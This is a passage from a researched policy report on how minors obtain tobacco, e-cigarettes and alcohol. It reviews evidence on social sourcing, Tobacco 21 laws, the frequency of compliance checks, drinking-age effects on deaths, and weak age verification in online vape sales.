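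Friends and relatives only partly replaced shops, however. In Monitoring the Future, the share of tenth-grade smokers who had asked a friend or relative to buy cigarettes for them in the past month fell from 66.9 per cent in 1997–2001 to 61.9 per cent in 2010–2013. Friends and relatives therefore became a more important source mainly because purchases in shops fell faster. The survey question doesn't cover cigarettes that friends gave away.

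Teenagers also came to see cigarettes as harder to get. The Institute of Medicine committee reports that the share of eighth-graders who thought they could get them fairly or very easily fell from 77 per cent in 1996 to 50 per cent in 2013. Among tenth-graders, the share fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Some of this change may be because fewer of their friends smoked.

In a study of Oregon teenagers, eleventh-graders relied more on other people and less on shops for tobacco where shops complied better with the law, while eighth-graders relied more on shops and less on other people. The committee's explanation is that eleventh-graders were more likely to know someone old enough to buy, while the eighth-graders' friends were also under age. Once shops refused those friends, the eighth-graders lost their suppliers and had to try the shops themselves.

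### Sources of vapes

In the 2021 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 32.3 per cent of pupils who vaped had got their vapes from a friend, 31.1 per cent had bought them, and 28.7 per cent had asked someone else to buy them (Gentzke, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Tobacco Product Use and Associated Factors Among Middle and High School Students*). Among pupils who smoked cigarettes, 22.0 per cent had bought their own and 18.4 per cent had got them from a friend. By then the legal age for buying tobacco was 21 throughout the United States, so nearly all of these purchases were illegal.

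Surveys of vaping also differ on how common social sourcing is. *How do underage youth access e-cigarettes*, a review of studies from places with age limits, found that social sourcing was the most common route in most surveys, and that friends were the main suppliers. The one survey in which shops were the most common source included only teenagers who owned a device, so it missed those who borrowed one. The website Counter Tobacco cites a national survey in which over 43 per cent of underage vapers got their devices from a retailer. Both kinds of survey could be right, because a teenager can buy a device from a shop and share it with several friends.

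### Why the age of 21

Much of the interest in a higher age limit comes from concern that 18-year-olds supply younger teenagers. In the 2012 survey, 71.1 per cent of 18-year-old smokers bought their own cigarettes, which was then legal in most states. Many 18-year-olds are still at school, so a 15-year-old could easily know several of them, whereas few 15-year-olds have friends aged 21.

The number of possible suppliers matters even if each one's willingness stays the same. Suppose a 16-year-old knows five people who can lawfully buy cigarettes, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of agreeing to supply them. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. If a higher age limit leaves only one such person, the chance falls to 33 per cent.

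The Institute of Medicine's *The Effect on Tobacco Use of Raising the Minimum Age* (2015) used this reasoning to predict how much three possible age limits would reduce smoking initiation, defined as having smoked 100 cigarettes in a lifetime.

| Age group | Limit of 19 | Limit of 21 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 5% fewer start | 15% fewer | 15% fewer |
| 15–17 | 10% | 25% | 30% |
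| 18 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 19–20 | not affected | 15% | 20% |

The committee expected a limit of 19 to achieve little, because 19-year-olds still mix with school pupils. It expected much more from a limit of 21, but little further benefit from 25 for the youngest group, since few of them know anyone aged 21. Among 100,000 people, about 30,000 of whom would otherwise have become smokers by 40, it estimated that a limit of 21 would prevent about 3,000 from starting and lead another 600 to start later. These figures are the committee members' judgements, informed by the effects of other policies.

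The table also contains a testable prediction. Shops could not legally sell to 16-year-olds even before the change, so if the limit of 21 reduces smoking at 16, it must do so indirectly, by reducing supply from older friends, making clerks more careful with all young customers, or making smoking less acceptable. The committee expected this indirect effect to be larger than the direct effect on people aged 18 to 20.

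### Needham and its neighbours

Needham, a town near Boston, raised its age limit for tobacco sales to 19 in 2003, 20 in 2004 and 21 in 2005. Researchers compared it with 16 nearby communities without similar rules, using surveys of more than 16,000 high school pupils every two years. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of pupils who had smoked in the past 30 days fell from 12.9 to 6.7 per cent in Needham and from 14.8 to 12.0 per cent in the other communities. The fall in Needham was 3.4 percentage points larger. Drinking fell at about the same rate in both, which suggests that the difference was specific to tobacco.

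The researchers had no survey from before the change. Smoking in Needham had already fallen from 20 to 15 per cent between 2003 and 2005, while it stayed at 21 per cent in Massachusetts as a whole. The first increases in the age limit may have caused that fall, but something else about the town might have caused it instead. After 2010, smoking fell faster in the neighbouring communities. Needham also banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2009.

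The evidence from Needham doesn't show that friends stopped supplying cigarettes. Among smokers under 18 there, the share who bought cigarettes in shops fell from 18.4 to 11.6 per cent between 2006 and 2012, while it hardly changed in other communities. In 2008, Needham's shops refused test buyers under 18 in all 57 compliance checks. Stricter clerks could account for much of the decline in smoking.

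### State and city laws

*What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age* (Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies of American laws that set the limit at 21. The studies gave 34 estimates of the effect on smoking or cigarette sales. Sixteen showed a statistically significant benefit, 14 showed no significant effect, one showed significantly more smoking, and three had no significance test. Davies and colleagues rated none of the estimates as low risk for bias, and put Needham's in the highest-risk category. The table gives some of the results for smoking, where a ratio below 1 means less smoking under the higher limit. Some are odds ratios and others are risk ratios, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

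| Laws studied | Group | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Ages 18–20 | 0.58 | 0.39–0.74 |
| California | Ages 18–20 | 1.01 | 0.76–1.34 |
| State, county and local laws | Grade 12 | 0.74 | 0.60–0.91 |
| State, county and local laws | Grade 10 | 0.96 | 0.75–1.23 |
| State, county and local laws | Grade 8 | 0.91 | 0.69–1.20 |
| City and county laws | Grade 11 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.48 |
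| City and county laws | Grades 8–9 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.99 |
| California | Grades 7, 9 and 11 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.01 |
| New York City | Grades 9–12 | 1.40 | 1.10–1.80 |

The Californian result for younger pupils deserves more attention than its ratio alone would justify, because it rests on almost three million survey responses and its confidence interval includes reductions of at most 3 per cent in the odds of smoking. The New York result is less certain. A second estimate that included younger pupils was not statistically significant, and the New York researchers reported that the city had done little to monitor shops.

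Davies and colleagues found moderate-quality evidence of less smoking among people aged 18 to 20, and low-quality evidence of less smoking among those aged 11 to 17. The Institute of Medicine committee had predicted the reverse. Davies and colleagues suggest that younger teenagers may take longer to respond because the law affects them mainly through changing attitudes and the supply of tobacco from older people. Studies covering several laws found a benefit in 71 per cent of their analyses, compared with 18 per cent for studies of one law. The places that acted first already had relatively few young smokers, which left less room for improvement.

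Hansen, Sabia, McNichols and Bryan offer the best support for the theory that younger teenagers get tobacco through older friends. They found that state laws raising the purchase age to 21 reduced smoking and vaping among 18-year-old high school pupils, and also among 16- and 17-year-olds, who rely heavily on older schoolmates for supply. They also concluded that raising the age now deters youth smoking more effectively than raising cigarette taxes.

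In *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales* (2024), Abouk, De and Pesko found that past-month smoking fell by about 2.1 percentage points among twelfth-graders, with no significant change in grades 8 and 10. They also found more identity checks in shops. In the counties with the largest shares of people under 21, cigarette sales fell by 12.4 per cent and e-cigarette sales by 69.3 per cent. The fall in e-cigarette sales is hard to attribute to the age limit alone, because that would mean people under 21 had been buying most of the e-cigarettes.

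Few of these results suggest that teenagers switched to something else. Smoking and vaping fell together in both studies. *Beyond Tobacco Prevention* (2026) also notes that the state laws reduced alcohol and marijuana use in some groups of pupils.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the evidence base*, pooled seven estimates from four studies that compared places with and without the higher limit, before and after it took effect. Smoking among people aged 11 to 20 was one percentage point lower with the limit (confidence interval from 3 points lower to 0.3 points higher). One point would be a substantial reduction where few young people smoke, as in the United States, where 6.0 per cent of high school pupils smoked in 2019. But the result is not statistically significant, and Li and colleagues expect the effect in a new setting to lie between a fall of five points and a rise of two.

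### The federal law of 2019

Congress raised the age limit to 21 nationwide on 20 December 2019. This law is harder to evaluate than the state laws because it left no state with a lower limit for comparison, and the Covid-19 pandemic changed teenagers' social lives within three months. Young people became less likely to think cigarettes were easy to get. But most of those who tried to buy cigarettes in 2020 succeeded, according to *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law* (Agaku, Nkosi and colleagues, 2022).

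A new age limit can change little in shops at first. A 19-year-old visited the same 15 New Jersey retailers repeatedly before and after the state raised its limit to 21 in 2017. After the change, 63.3 per cent of attempts to buy still succeeded, Counter Tobacco reports, although the state's official violation rate was 13.6 per cent. If 19-year-olds can still buy cigarettes, they can also still pass them on to younger friends, which the limit of 21 was mainly meant to prevent.

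### What keeps friends supplying

Minors get tobacco from friends and relatives most often where a legal buyer is close in age. In Britain, where the limit is 18, the odds of getting cigarettes from somewhere other than a supermarket or small shop were roughly three times as high for smokers aged 14 to 17 as for those aged 18, according to *Changing awareness and sources of tobacco and e-cigarettes among children and adolescents*.

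Sharing is also cheap. Giving away one cigarette costs a smoker a twentieth of a pack, and lending a vape costs even less. Buying a whole pack for someone takes more effort, and proxy buyers may want a small payment or some of the cigarettes. The Institute of Medicine's *Other Considerations for Policy Makers* (2015) argues that this extra time, effort and money is why friends only partly replace shops as a source. Teenagers with no older friends need the most time, effort and money to get tobacco.

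Friends and relatives who supply tobacco run little risk of punishment. By 2015, 48 states and the District of Columbia banned giving tobacco to minors or buying it for them, and Hawaii County could fine anyone who supplied a person under 21 up to $2,000. But the committee found no evidence that any state enforced these bans against friends, relatives or proxy buyers, so nobody could measure whether penalties deterred them. It did not expect states to start enforcing them, because the public would probably oppose prosecuting young adults for sharing cigarettes. It thought sustained enforcement could reduce smoking by more than it had projected.

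Measures aimed at shops have done little to directly reduce supply from friends. In the Minnesota trial described in Section 2, the campaign made teenagers think cigarettes were harder to get from shops, but not from other people. Finland raised its age limit in 1995, with no immediate effect on smoking. Smoking among 14- and 16-year-olds fell only after 2000, when the government required retailers to adopt plans for preventing underage sales, even though teenagers could still get tobacco from friends.

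In 2015, most states instead punished minors for buying, possessing or using tobacco, with fines of $5 to $300, and nine could also suspend or restrict their driving licences. Some states kept these penalties when they raised the limit to 21 (Marynak, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020, *State and Territorial Laws Prohibiting Sales of Tobacco Products*). One of the studies that Davies and colleagues reviewed found that these penalties weakened the effect of the higher limit. Li and colleagues cite a study that found state laws had no overall effect on adolescent smoking, but that smoking was lower where the law required retailers to hold a licence, set penalties for violations and allowed towns to adopt stricter rules.

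## Alcohol: how often sellers must be checked, and what an imperfect limit achieves

The tobacco studies did not establish how often inspectors need to visit a seller. Alcohol researchers have studied this question by sending test buyers to the same bars and shops for years and recording how sales changed after each official check. Alcohol research also provides strong evidence on whether an age limit can reduce deaths even though many young people break it.

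### How long the effect of a check lasts

Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson (2005), in *Preventing youth access to alcohol*, followed 942 sellers in 20 cities in the American Midwest for four years. Of these, 340 were shops and 602 were places that served alcohol to drink on the premises, such as bars, restaurants and bowling alleys ("bars" from here on). Every other week, the researchers sent buyers to some of the sellers in each city. The buyers were at least 21, but a panel judged that they looked younger, and they showed no identification. They made 7,242 attempts, about eight per seller, and succeeded in roughly one in five, according to *Police alcohol checks put sales to teens on ice*, an account by UF Health, part of Wagenaar's university.

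These visits only measured sales. State and local authorities enforced the law, making 959 compliance checks of their own and citing the sellers who failed. Immediately after a check, the checked seller was 17 per cent less likely to sell to a young-looking buyer, but the effect soon faded.

| Time since the official check | Reduction in sales, shops | Reduction in sales, bars |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 17% | 17% |
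| Two weeks | 11% | 14% |
| Two months | 3% | 11% |
| Three months | None | 8.2% |

These are relative reductions, so a shop that usually sold to 20 out of every 100 young-looking buyers would sell to about 17 just after a check. The effect may have lasted longer in bars because a bar's whole business depends on its licence, whereas a supermarket without one can still sell groceries.

The trial also tested a course for managers on handling the risks of selling alcohol. About a third of the sellers in that part of the study volunteered for it. Volunteers are probably more careful than other sellers, yet UF Health reports that the training had virtually no effect on illegal sales.

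The shop figures fit a curve in which the effect of a check halves about every three and a half weeks. If each new check restores the full 17 per cent reduction, the average reduction when checks are *T* weeks apart is 17 × (1 − e^(−0.2*T*)) ÷ 0.2*T*. The table applies this to a shop that would otherwise sell in 20 attempts out of 100.

| Interval between checks | Average reduction | Sales per 100 attempts |
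|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.6% | 19.7 |
| Six months | 3.3% | 19.3 |
| Three months | 6.1% | 18.8 |
| One month | 11.4% | 17.7 |
| Two weeks | 14.0% | 17.2 |

By this estimate, annual visits prevent almost no illegal sales, and even monthly visits leave most of them in place. Real programmes seem to do better. NHTSA cites a review of eight high-quality studies in which compliance checks reduced sales to underage buyers by 42 per cent on average. The two results are compatible because Wagenaar and colleagues measured the added effect of one recent check on one seller, in cities where many sellers probably already expected occasional checks. A sustained programme can also change what sellers expect all year round. Wagenaar reports that American sellers served young-looking buyers in 50 to 80 per cent of attempts in the early 1990s, compared with about 20 per cent in the trial, and he attributes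 part of the drop to stricter enforcement.

### Whether a check changes the neighbours

The 2005 study found little sign that checks influenced sellers elsewhere in the same city. In *Do alcohol compliance checks decrease underage sales at neighboring establishments?*, Erickson and colleagues (2013) used the trial's data to look for effects nearer each check. They divided the area within 500 metres of each seller into four rings and tested whether a recent check in any ring made a sale less likely. Sellers were less likely to serve young-looking buyers if a neighbour within 125 metres had been checked in the past 90 days. The effect shrank rapidly with distance.

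Erickson and colleagues had expected this because they thought a seller who had just been checked would warn nearby businesses. If that is the reason, inspectors could check different sellers on a busy street in turn, and each visit would remind the whole street. An isolated shop would need its own visits. The warnings would give neighbours a reason to be careful only while they think inspectors are around, so spillover would let a few checks influence more sellers but wouldn't make the effect permanent.

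### How often agencies check

In a national survey of American enforcement agencies from 2010 and 2011, just over a third of local agencies and just over two-thirds of state agencies made any compliance checks on alcohol sellers (Erickson and colleagues, 2014, *Current use of underage alcohol compliance checks by enforcement agencies*). Only 4 to 6 per cent of the agencies that made checks followed all four practices that the researchers considered optimal: checking every seller, doing so at least three or four times a year, returning within three months of a failure, and penalising the licence holder as well as the clerk.

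Enforcement has since declined. University of Minnesota researchers surveyed the same agencies in 2010 and 2019 and found that the share using compliance checks fell from 41.9 to 36.4 per cent, according to *Use of Law Enforcement Strategies to Curb Underage Drinking Has Decreased*, a summary on the Association of American Universities' website. In 2019, 66.5 per cent of the agencies punished young drinkers, although Kathleen Lenk, who led the study, says reducing access works better than punishing minors.

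### Notice, publicity and penalties

NHTSA advises telling sellers that checks are happening but not when. The public should be told too, since publicity may discourage young people from trying to buy alcohol.

An experiment in Lithuania suggests that a warning alone may achieve little. Shops there may not sell alcohol to anyone under 20, and must ask customers under 25 for proof of age. In 2022, researchers sent buyers who were at least 20 but under 25 into 239 shops. *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age* reports that staff in 107 of the shops (44.8 per cent) were willing to sell without seeing a document. The researchers later repeated the test in two cities after telling shops that a study was under way, and the results did not differ significantly. The repeat was small and could have missed a moderate improvement. Shops also had little to fear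 from a research visit.

Feedback after a test may work better. *Effectiveness of a Community-Based Intervention to Increase Supermarket Vendors' Compliance*, a Spanish pilot study, cites earlier research in which shop owners who received letters with their own test results improved more than owners who did not. Most of those interviewed said they had told their staff about the letter. Letters are cheap and reach the person who can change how the shop works.

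The same reasoning favours penalties on the licence holder. *Reducing Youth Access to Alcohol*, from NABCA, an association of state alcohol authorities, reports that illegal sales continue even where clerks face dismissal for them. Researchers traced the problem to inattention in a repetitive job, and clerks who failed checks often said they had thought the buyer was old enough. Harsher penalties for clerks do not fix inattention, but a licence holder can install a till that requires a birth date or have a supervisor run test purchases. In Lithuania, a sale without a document was more likely when the buyer was the only person in the queue, so a busy till does not seem to be the main cause.

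*Strategies to Prevent Underage Drinking*, an American review, suggests that fines and licence suspensions that grow with each offence may make checks more effective, since certainty of punishment is a key part of deterrence. But rising penalties have little effect where inspectors call only once a year. Suppose a shop sells to one underage buyer in five, and a repeat offence must fall within 12 months to count. With one check a year, the shop has a 20 per cent chance of failing that year and no chance of reaching the second penalty. With four checks, it has a 59 per cent chance of failing at least once and an 18 per cent chance of failing at least twice.

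### Sustained checks in South Carolina

Police in South Carolina made almost 65,000 compliance checks on alcohol sellers between 2006 and 2016, more than 500 a month, and sellers failed nearly 9,000 of them. Enforcement grew until 2008, shrank when funding fell, and then grew again. The share of checks that ended in a sale fell when enforcement grew and rose when it shrank, and was about 9 per cent by the end of 2016.

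Newswise's *Statewide retail alcohol compliance checks cut drink driving crashes* describes how George, Holder and colleagues compared these records with road crashes. Alcohol-related crashes among drivers under 21 fell as checks increased, rose some time after checks declined, and fell again when checks resumed. The researchers estimate that the programme reduced these crashes by 18 to 29 per cent during the years of steady enforcement, depending on how they identified alcohol's involvement. Crashes among older drivers rose between 2011 and 2016, so safer roads in general cannot explain the result.

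This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because crashes fell when enforcement increased and rose when it declined. But it covers only one state. Teenage drinking was also falling across the country in those years, and comparing teenagers with drivers over 21 is an imperfect way to account for that trend.

### False identity cards and adult suppliers

Checks that use test buyers without identification do not measure how many minors use a false card, and estimates of that number vary widely. Newswise's *Fake ID ownership increases risk for alcohol problems among college freshman* reports that 7.7 per cent of new students at colleges in several American regions owned one. HECAOD's *How strong is the fake ID effect?*, from a centre on student drinking at Ohio State University, summarises two other student samples. In one, 38.5 per cent had a false card. In the other,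 which followed students over time, ownership peaked at 39 per cent in the third year. Few students therefore seem to arrive at college with a card, and many get one before they turn 21.

Clerks miss most false IDs. *Fake ID Laws 2020* (2020), a digest from an organisation funded by the alcohol industry, cites a survey of 1,098 underage students at a Midwestern university. It found that 21 per cent had a false ID. Of those, 93.5 per cent had used it, and only 29.1 per cent had ever been caught. Some states also punish people who lend a minor a genuine ID.

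People with fake IDs drink more, but the IDs may not be the reason. When the researchers in the Ohio State summary matched students who had fake IDs with similar students who didn't, the difference in binge drinking disappeared in one sample and remained in the other.

Minors get far more alcohol from adults than by using fake IDs. From 2008 to 2010, only 8.7 per cent of drinkers aged 12 to 20 had bought their own alcohol the last time they drank, according to SAMHSA's *State Estimates of Underage Alcohol Use and Self-Purchase of Alcohol* (2012). Another federal report, quoted by the website Drug Policy Facts, found that 21.6 per cent had given someone else money to buy it, 25.8 per cent had received it free from an unrelated adult and 6.4 per cent had got it from a parent or guardian. The share of enforcement agencies that pursued adults who supply minors fell from 48.5 per cent in 2010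 to 33.9 per cent in 2019, according to AAU.

### How many still drink

About 5.4 million Americans aged 12 to 20, almost 14 per cent of the age group, drank alcohol in a typical month of 2025, according to *Statistics on Underage Drinking*, from the same industry-funded organisation. The rate was 26.6 per cent in 2008 to 2010. The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against combining the newest data with figures from before 2021.

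Underage drinking is most common just below the legal age. SAMHSA's *Trends in Substance Use among Young Adults* (2025) gives the 2024 drinking rates on either side of that age.

| In the past month, 2024 | Aged 18–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol | 27.2% | 58.9% |
| Binge drank (four or more drinks on one occasion for women, five or more for men) | 16.3% | 32.5% |

More than a quarter of people aged 18 to 20 drank illegally in the past month, but they were less than half as likely to drink as people a few years older. We can't attribute the whole gap to the law, because the older people also have more money and are less likely to live with their parents.

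### The drinking age and deaths

Changes in state drinking ages let researchers isolate the effect of the limit. Between 1970 and 1976, 30 states lowered their drinking age. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states with a limit below 21, and by the end of 1988 all of them had raised it to 21. The economist Dee compared states before and after the change and estimated in 1999 that the higher limit reduced traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20 by at least 9 per cent.

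A second method, called a regression discontinuity, compares people just under and just over 21. The two groups differ little, except that the older one may legally buy alcohol. If deaths rise gradually with age and then jump at 21, legal access is the likely cause of the jump. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin found that drinking increased at 21 and total deaths rose by 9 per cent. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14 per cent and suicides by 15 per cent.

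Both methods suggest that a drinking age of 18 would cause about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 18 to 20, according to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), a blog post on the two economists' later work. That is roughly 1,000 deaths a year among the approximately 13 million Americans of that age. Injuries are far more common. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017) reports that at 21, hospital admissions rise by 8.4 and emergency visits by 71.3 per 10,000 people a year.

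The drinking age of 21 reduced deaths among young people even though shops often failed to check ages. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, a review from 1996, estimated that it saved well over 1,000 lives a year, at a time when buyers who looked under 21 could buy alcohol without identification in at least half of their attempts.

### The critics' case

In 2008, more than 100 American college presidents and other officials began signing the Amethyst Initiative, which called for a public re-examination of the legal drinking age. They argued that the limit was not working and made young people's drinking more dangerous. Carpenter and Dobkin (2011), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, replied that the limit clearly reduces drinking and its main harms.

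The most detailed statistical challenge is Miron and Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009). They extended Dee's data to 2005 and at first found a similar effect, with a limit of 21 reducing traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20 by about 8 per cent. Without the four states that changed first (Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey), the estimate shrank to 3.5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. In states that changed after 1984, under federal pressure, it was close to zero. In the early states, deaths fell by about 17 per cent in the year of the change, but the reduction was no longer significant one to two years later. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the new limit disrupted the networks through which young people got alcohol, but that young people soon rebuilt them.

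The early states may have raised the age because residents already wanted action against drunk driving, and other measures could then explain part of the fall. This is a serious objection to the older studies. But the estimate for the later states is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 per cent fewer deaths to 7 per cent more, so it does not exclude the effect found in the country as a whole. Miron and Tetelbaum also found that deaths in the later states rose by about 10 per cent one to two years after the limit went up. The law seems unlikely to have caused so large a rise, and deaths there seem to have been increasing before the change, which suggests that their model attributed the effect of something else to the law.

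They object to the comparison at 21 on different grounds. Other causes of death might change at that age. The jump in deaths might also occur at whatever age young people first gain legal access, in which case a lower limit would only move the deaths to younger people.

In Canada, where the drinking age is 18 or 19 depending on the province, Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman's *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* found that the limit also reduces deaths among young men, so the effect does not depend on something peculiar to turning 21. The Canadian evidence does not settle whether a limit prevents deaths or only delays them, because deaths would be expected to jump at any limit if new drinkers are the ones at risk. The comparisons between states are better evidence on this, since they measure deaths across the whole group aged 18 to 20. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking*, a research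 review, adds that students who had finished school in states with a limit of 18 drank more at college than those from states with a limit of 21. This does not support the idea that young people drink more later to compensate for a higher limit.

The evidence on suicide is weaker than the evidence on road deaths. In *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, a preliminary analysis of later data, DeSimone found that the jump in suicides at 21 had shrunk and came entirely from suicides with guns. Federal law barred licensed dealers from selling handguns to anyone under 21, so alcohol may not be the only cause. The jump in road deaths was not statistically significant over DeSimone's whole period, but was highly significant from 2010 onwards.

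A limit that so many people break can still save lives, probably because it affects how much they drink. In Canada, the drinking age substantially reduced extreme drinking among young men but not among young women, and it reduced women's deaths much less. A limit can therefore prevent deaths even if most young men can still get some alcohol, as long as it makes large amounts harder to get. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* reports that some young people also obey the limit even without fear of punishment, because the law made teenage drinking less acceptable.

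## E-cigarettes: online orders by minors and the shift to cigarettes

Unlike the clerks in the shops and bars described so far, online sellers and companies that run chatbots can't look at the customer. Researchers have tested remote age checks by having minors order e-cigarettes online. Many studies have also examined whether teenagers who can't buy e-cigarettes switch to a worse product, cigarettes. Economists disagree about whether that happened.

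### Orders placed by minors

Between February and June 2014, Williams, Derrick and Ribisl supervised 11 non-smokers aged 14 to 17 as they ordered e-cigarettes from 98 popular websites. The buyers paid by credit card from a project office at the University of North Carolina. North Carolina had banned sales to minors, and since 2013 it had required online sellers to check each customer's age against public records.

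E-cigarettes arrived for 75 of the 98 orders. Five sellers refused because of the buyer's age, and 18 orders failed for other reasons, such as a faulty website. According to UNC Lineberger, the cancer centre where Williams works, the researchers let the teenagers give false birth dates. About a third of the sellers asked for a date of birth, but most of those did not check it against any records. Five sellers claimed to use a delivery company's age check, but none did.

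Delivery staff left 95 per cent of the parcels at the door and never tried to check anyone's age, according to Healio's *Online age-verification fails to prevent minors from purchasing e-cigarettes* (2015). The test's design contributed to this, since buyers chose the US Postal Service wherever a seller offered it. The Postal Service had no age-check service, and the researchers wanted to count the sellers who shipped without any possibility of a check.

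The Incidental Economist's *Minors can easily purchase e-cigarettes on the Internet* gives the success rate as about 94 per cent, leaving out the 18 orders that failed for reasons unrelated to age checks. That rate measures how often age checks failed to stop an order, while the lower rate of 76.5 per cent measures how often an order reached the minor. Neither is directly comparable with a violation rate in shops, because test buyers in shops must give their true age when asked. These buyers could lie, so the online figures include sales where the buyer got around an age check.

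Williams and Ribisl had already published a similar test for alcohol in 2012. Eight people aged 18 to 20 placed 100 orders between them with popular online sellers. They were told to lie on the order form but to tell delivery staff that they were under 21 (Partnership to End Addiction, 2012). In a third test, reported in *Cigarette sales to minors via the internet*, Williams, Derrick and Phillips had minors order ordinary cigarettes in early 2014.

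| | Alcohol (2011) | Cigarettes (2014) | E-cigarettes (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of buyers | 18–20 | 14–17 | 14–17 |
| Orders placed | 100 | 68 | 98 |
| Orders that arrived | 45 | 22 | 75 |
| Refused because of age | 28 | 0 | 5 |
| Failed for other reasons | 27 | 46 | 18 |
| Share that arrived, leaving out other failures | 62% | 100% | 94% |

Alcohol sellers and their delivery companies did best, although the buyers were older and so probably harder to spot as underage. Still, 59 per cent of the sellers used a weak age check or none when they took the order. According to the study's summary, reproduced in Alcohol Reports' *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors* (2012), delivery staff checked ages inconsistently, and about half of the checks they did make failed. A driver who asks for an age and hands over the parcel anyway makes the same mistake as the Californian clerks who looked at a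 test buyer's identification and still sold to them.

### Why most cigarette orders failed

No cigarette seller rejected a minor's order because of age. Only 32.4 per cent of the orders arrived, and all the rest failed because of problems processing the payment. In a 2003 study, before the government and the card companies acted, minors had managed to buy from nearly 92 per cent of online cigarette sellers.

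In 2005, PayPal and the major credit card companies agreed to stop handling illegal online cigarette sales, and FedEx, UPS and DHL stopped delivering cigarettes to American consumers. *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements* found that average monthly visitors to the most popular cigarette websites fell by more than two-thirds after the card ban and dropped further after the delivery ban. But the sites quickly switched to remaining options such as cheques and the Postal Service. Congress closed some of those gaps with the Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking (PACT) Act of 2009, which banned sending cigarettes by post and required sellers to verify age at purchase and delivery.

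Williams and Ribisl had recommended this approach because suing sellers one at a time achieves little. UNC Lineberger explains that a seller who loses in court can close one website and open another, but still needs someone to process the payment and deliver the parcel.

The two 2014 tests give a rough measure of what the payment and delivery rules achieved. The same research group ran both, using buyers of the same ages in overlapping months. E-cigarettes, which the rules did not yet cover, arrived more than twice as often as cigarettes. Age checks cannot explain the gap, since they stopped no cigarette orders. The restrictions also had drawbacks. A payment block stops adults along with minors, so it is a partial ban rather than an age gate. Nearly all the surviving sellers had moved overseas, and criminals made about $7,000 in fraudulent charges on the cards that Williams and colleagues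 had used.

### Identity checks at delivery

In 2020, Congress extended the PACT Act to e-cigarettes. The California Attorney General's Office's *Illegal E-Cigarette Sales* (2025), a letter to the online shopping platform Shopify, lists sellers' main duties. They must collect the buyer's name, birth date and address, and use a commercial database to confirm that the buyer is old enough. Someone aged 21 or over must sign for the parcel on delivery and show photo identification. The letter concludes that online sellers "rarely if ever" comply.

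Test purchases support this. Leas and colleagues asked 16 people in San Diego County to order flavoured e-cigarettes from 78 websites, and published the results in 2024. Of 156 attempts, 67 per cent ended in a delivery. UC San Diego's *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Sale Regulations* breaks down what happened at the door:

| At delivery | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| No contact with delivery staff | 78% |
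| Spoke to staff, who did not check identification | 15% |
| Staff looked at identification but did not scan it | 6% |
| Staff scanned identification | 1% |

The 1 per cent was a single buyer who missed the parcel and had to collect it from a mail room, according to *Identifying and Closing Loopholes in California Tobacco Policies*, published by TRDRP, the state programme that funded the research. The Postal Service carried 81 per cent of the deliveries, although the law forbids it to carry e-cigarettes.

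All 16 buyers were over 21, so the test measured how often anybody checked, not how often a minor would have succeeded. A minor might have failed the database check at the order stage, which an adult's details would pass. But even if every check at the door had stopped a minor, about 93 per cent of the parcels would still have got through, compared with 100 per cent in the 2014 test. The delivery rules have therefore made very little difference.

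Parcels often give delivery staff no reason to ask for ID. *From Click to Doorstep* (Leas, 2026), a set of slides on the San Diego research, reports that only 8.2 per cent of retailers labelled the package as tobacco, as the law requires. About one in ten of the rest put their real business name on it. Unlike a shop clerk, a driver may not know that they are handing over e-cigarettes.

Age checks on online orders are stricter than they were in 2014, but many shops still lack them. Donaldson, Beard and colleagues (2023), in *Online Purchase Attempts of Flavored E-Cigarettes to Minors in California*, had adult researchers pose as buyers under 21. They reached the end of the checkout in 12 of 23 attempts in 2022 and 14 of 23 in 2023. The researchers never submitted the orders, so at most these shares would have arrived. Leas (2024), in *Need for improved regulation of tobacco e-commerce*, cites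 a review of 64 online vape shops in which 49 let visitors in after they typed a birthday or clicked a button, and 19 required identification at checkout.

In 2026, Pearson, Bertrand and Panigrahi reviewed the websites of 58 e-cigarette shops and found that 88 per cent appeared to break at least one of three federal rules, on age checks, signatures and carriers. Truth Initiative, the anti-tobacco charity that ran the study, reports in *Lax enforcement of online e-cigarette sales puts youth at risk* that 72 per cent did not appear to ask for identification before the sale. Some shops may promise signature checks that drivers don't carry out, so actual compliance could be worse than these figures suggest.

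Regular inspections might reduce online sales to minors, as they did in shops, but few if any authorities routinely test online sellers. State officials interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to Enforcing E-Cigarette Regulations for Online Sales* (Lee, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) said they were unsure who has authority over sellers in other states or abroad, and that test purchases were difficult to make online for practical reasons.

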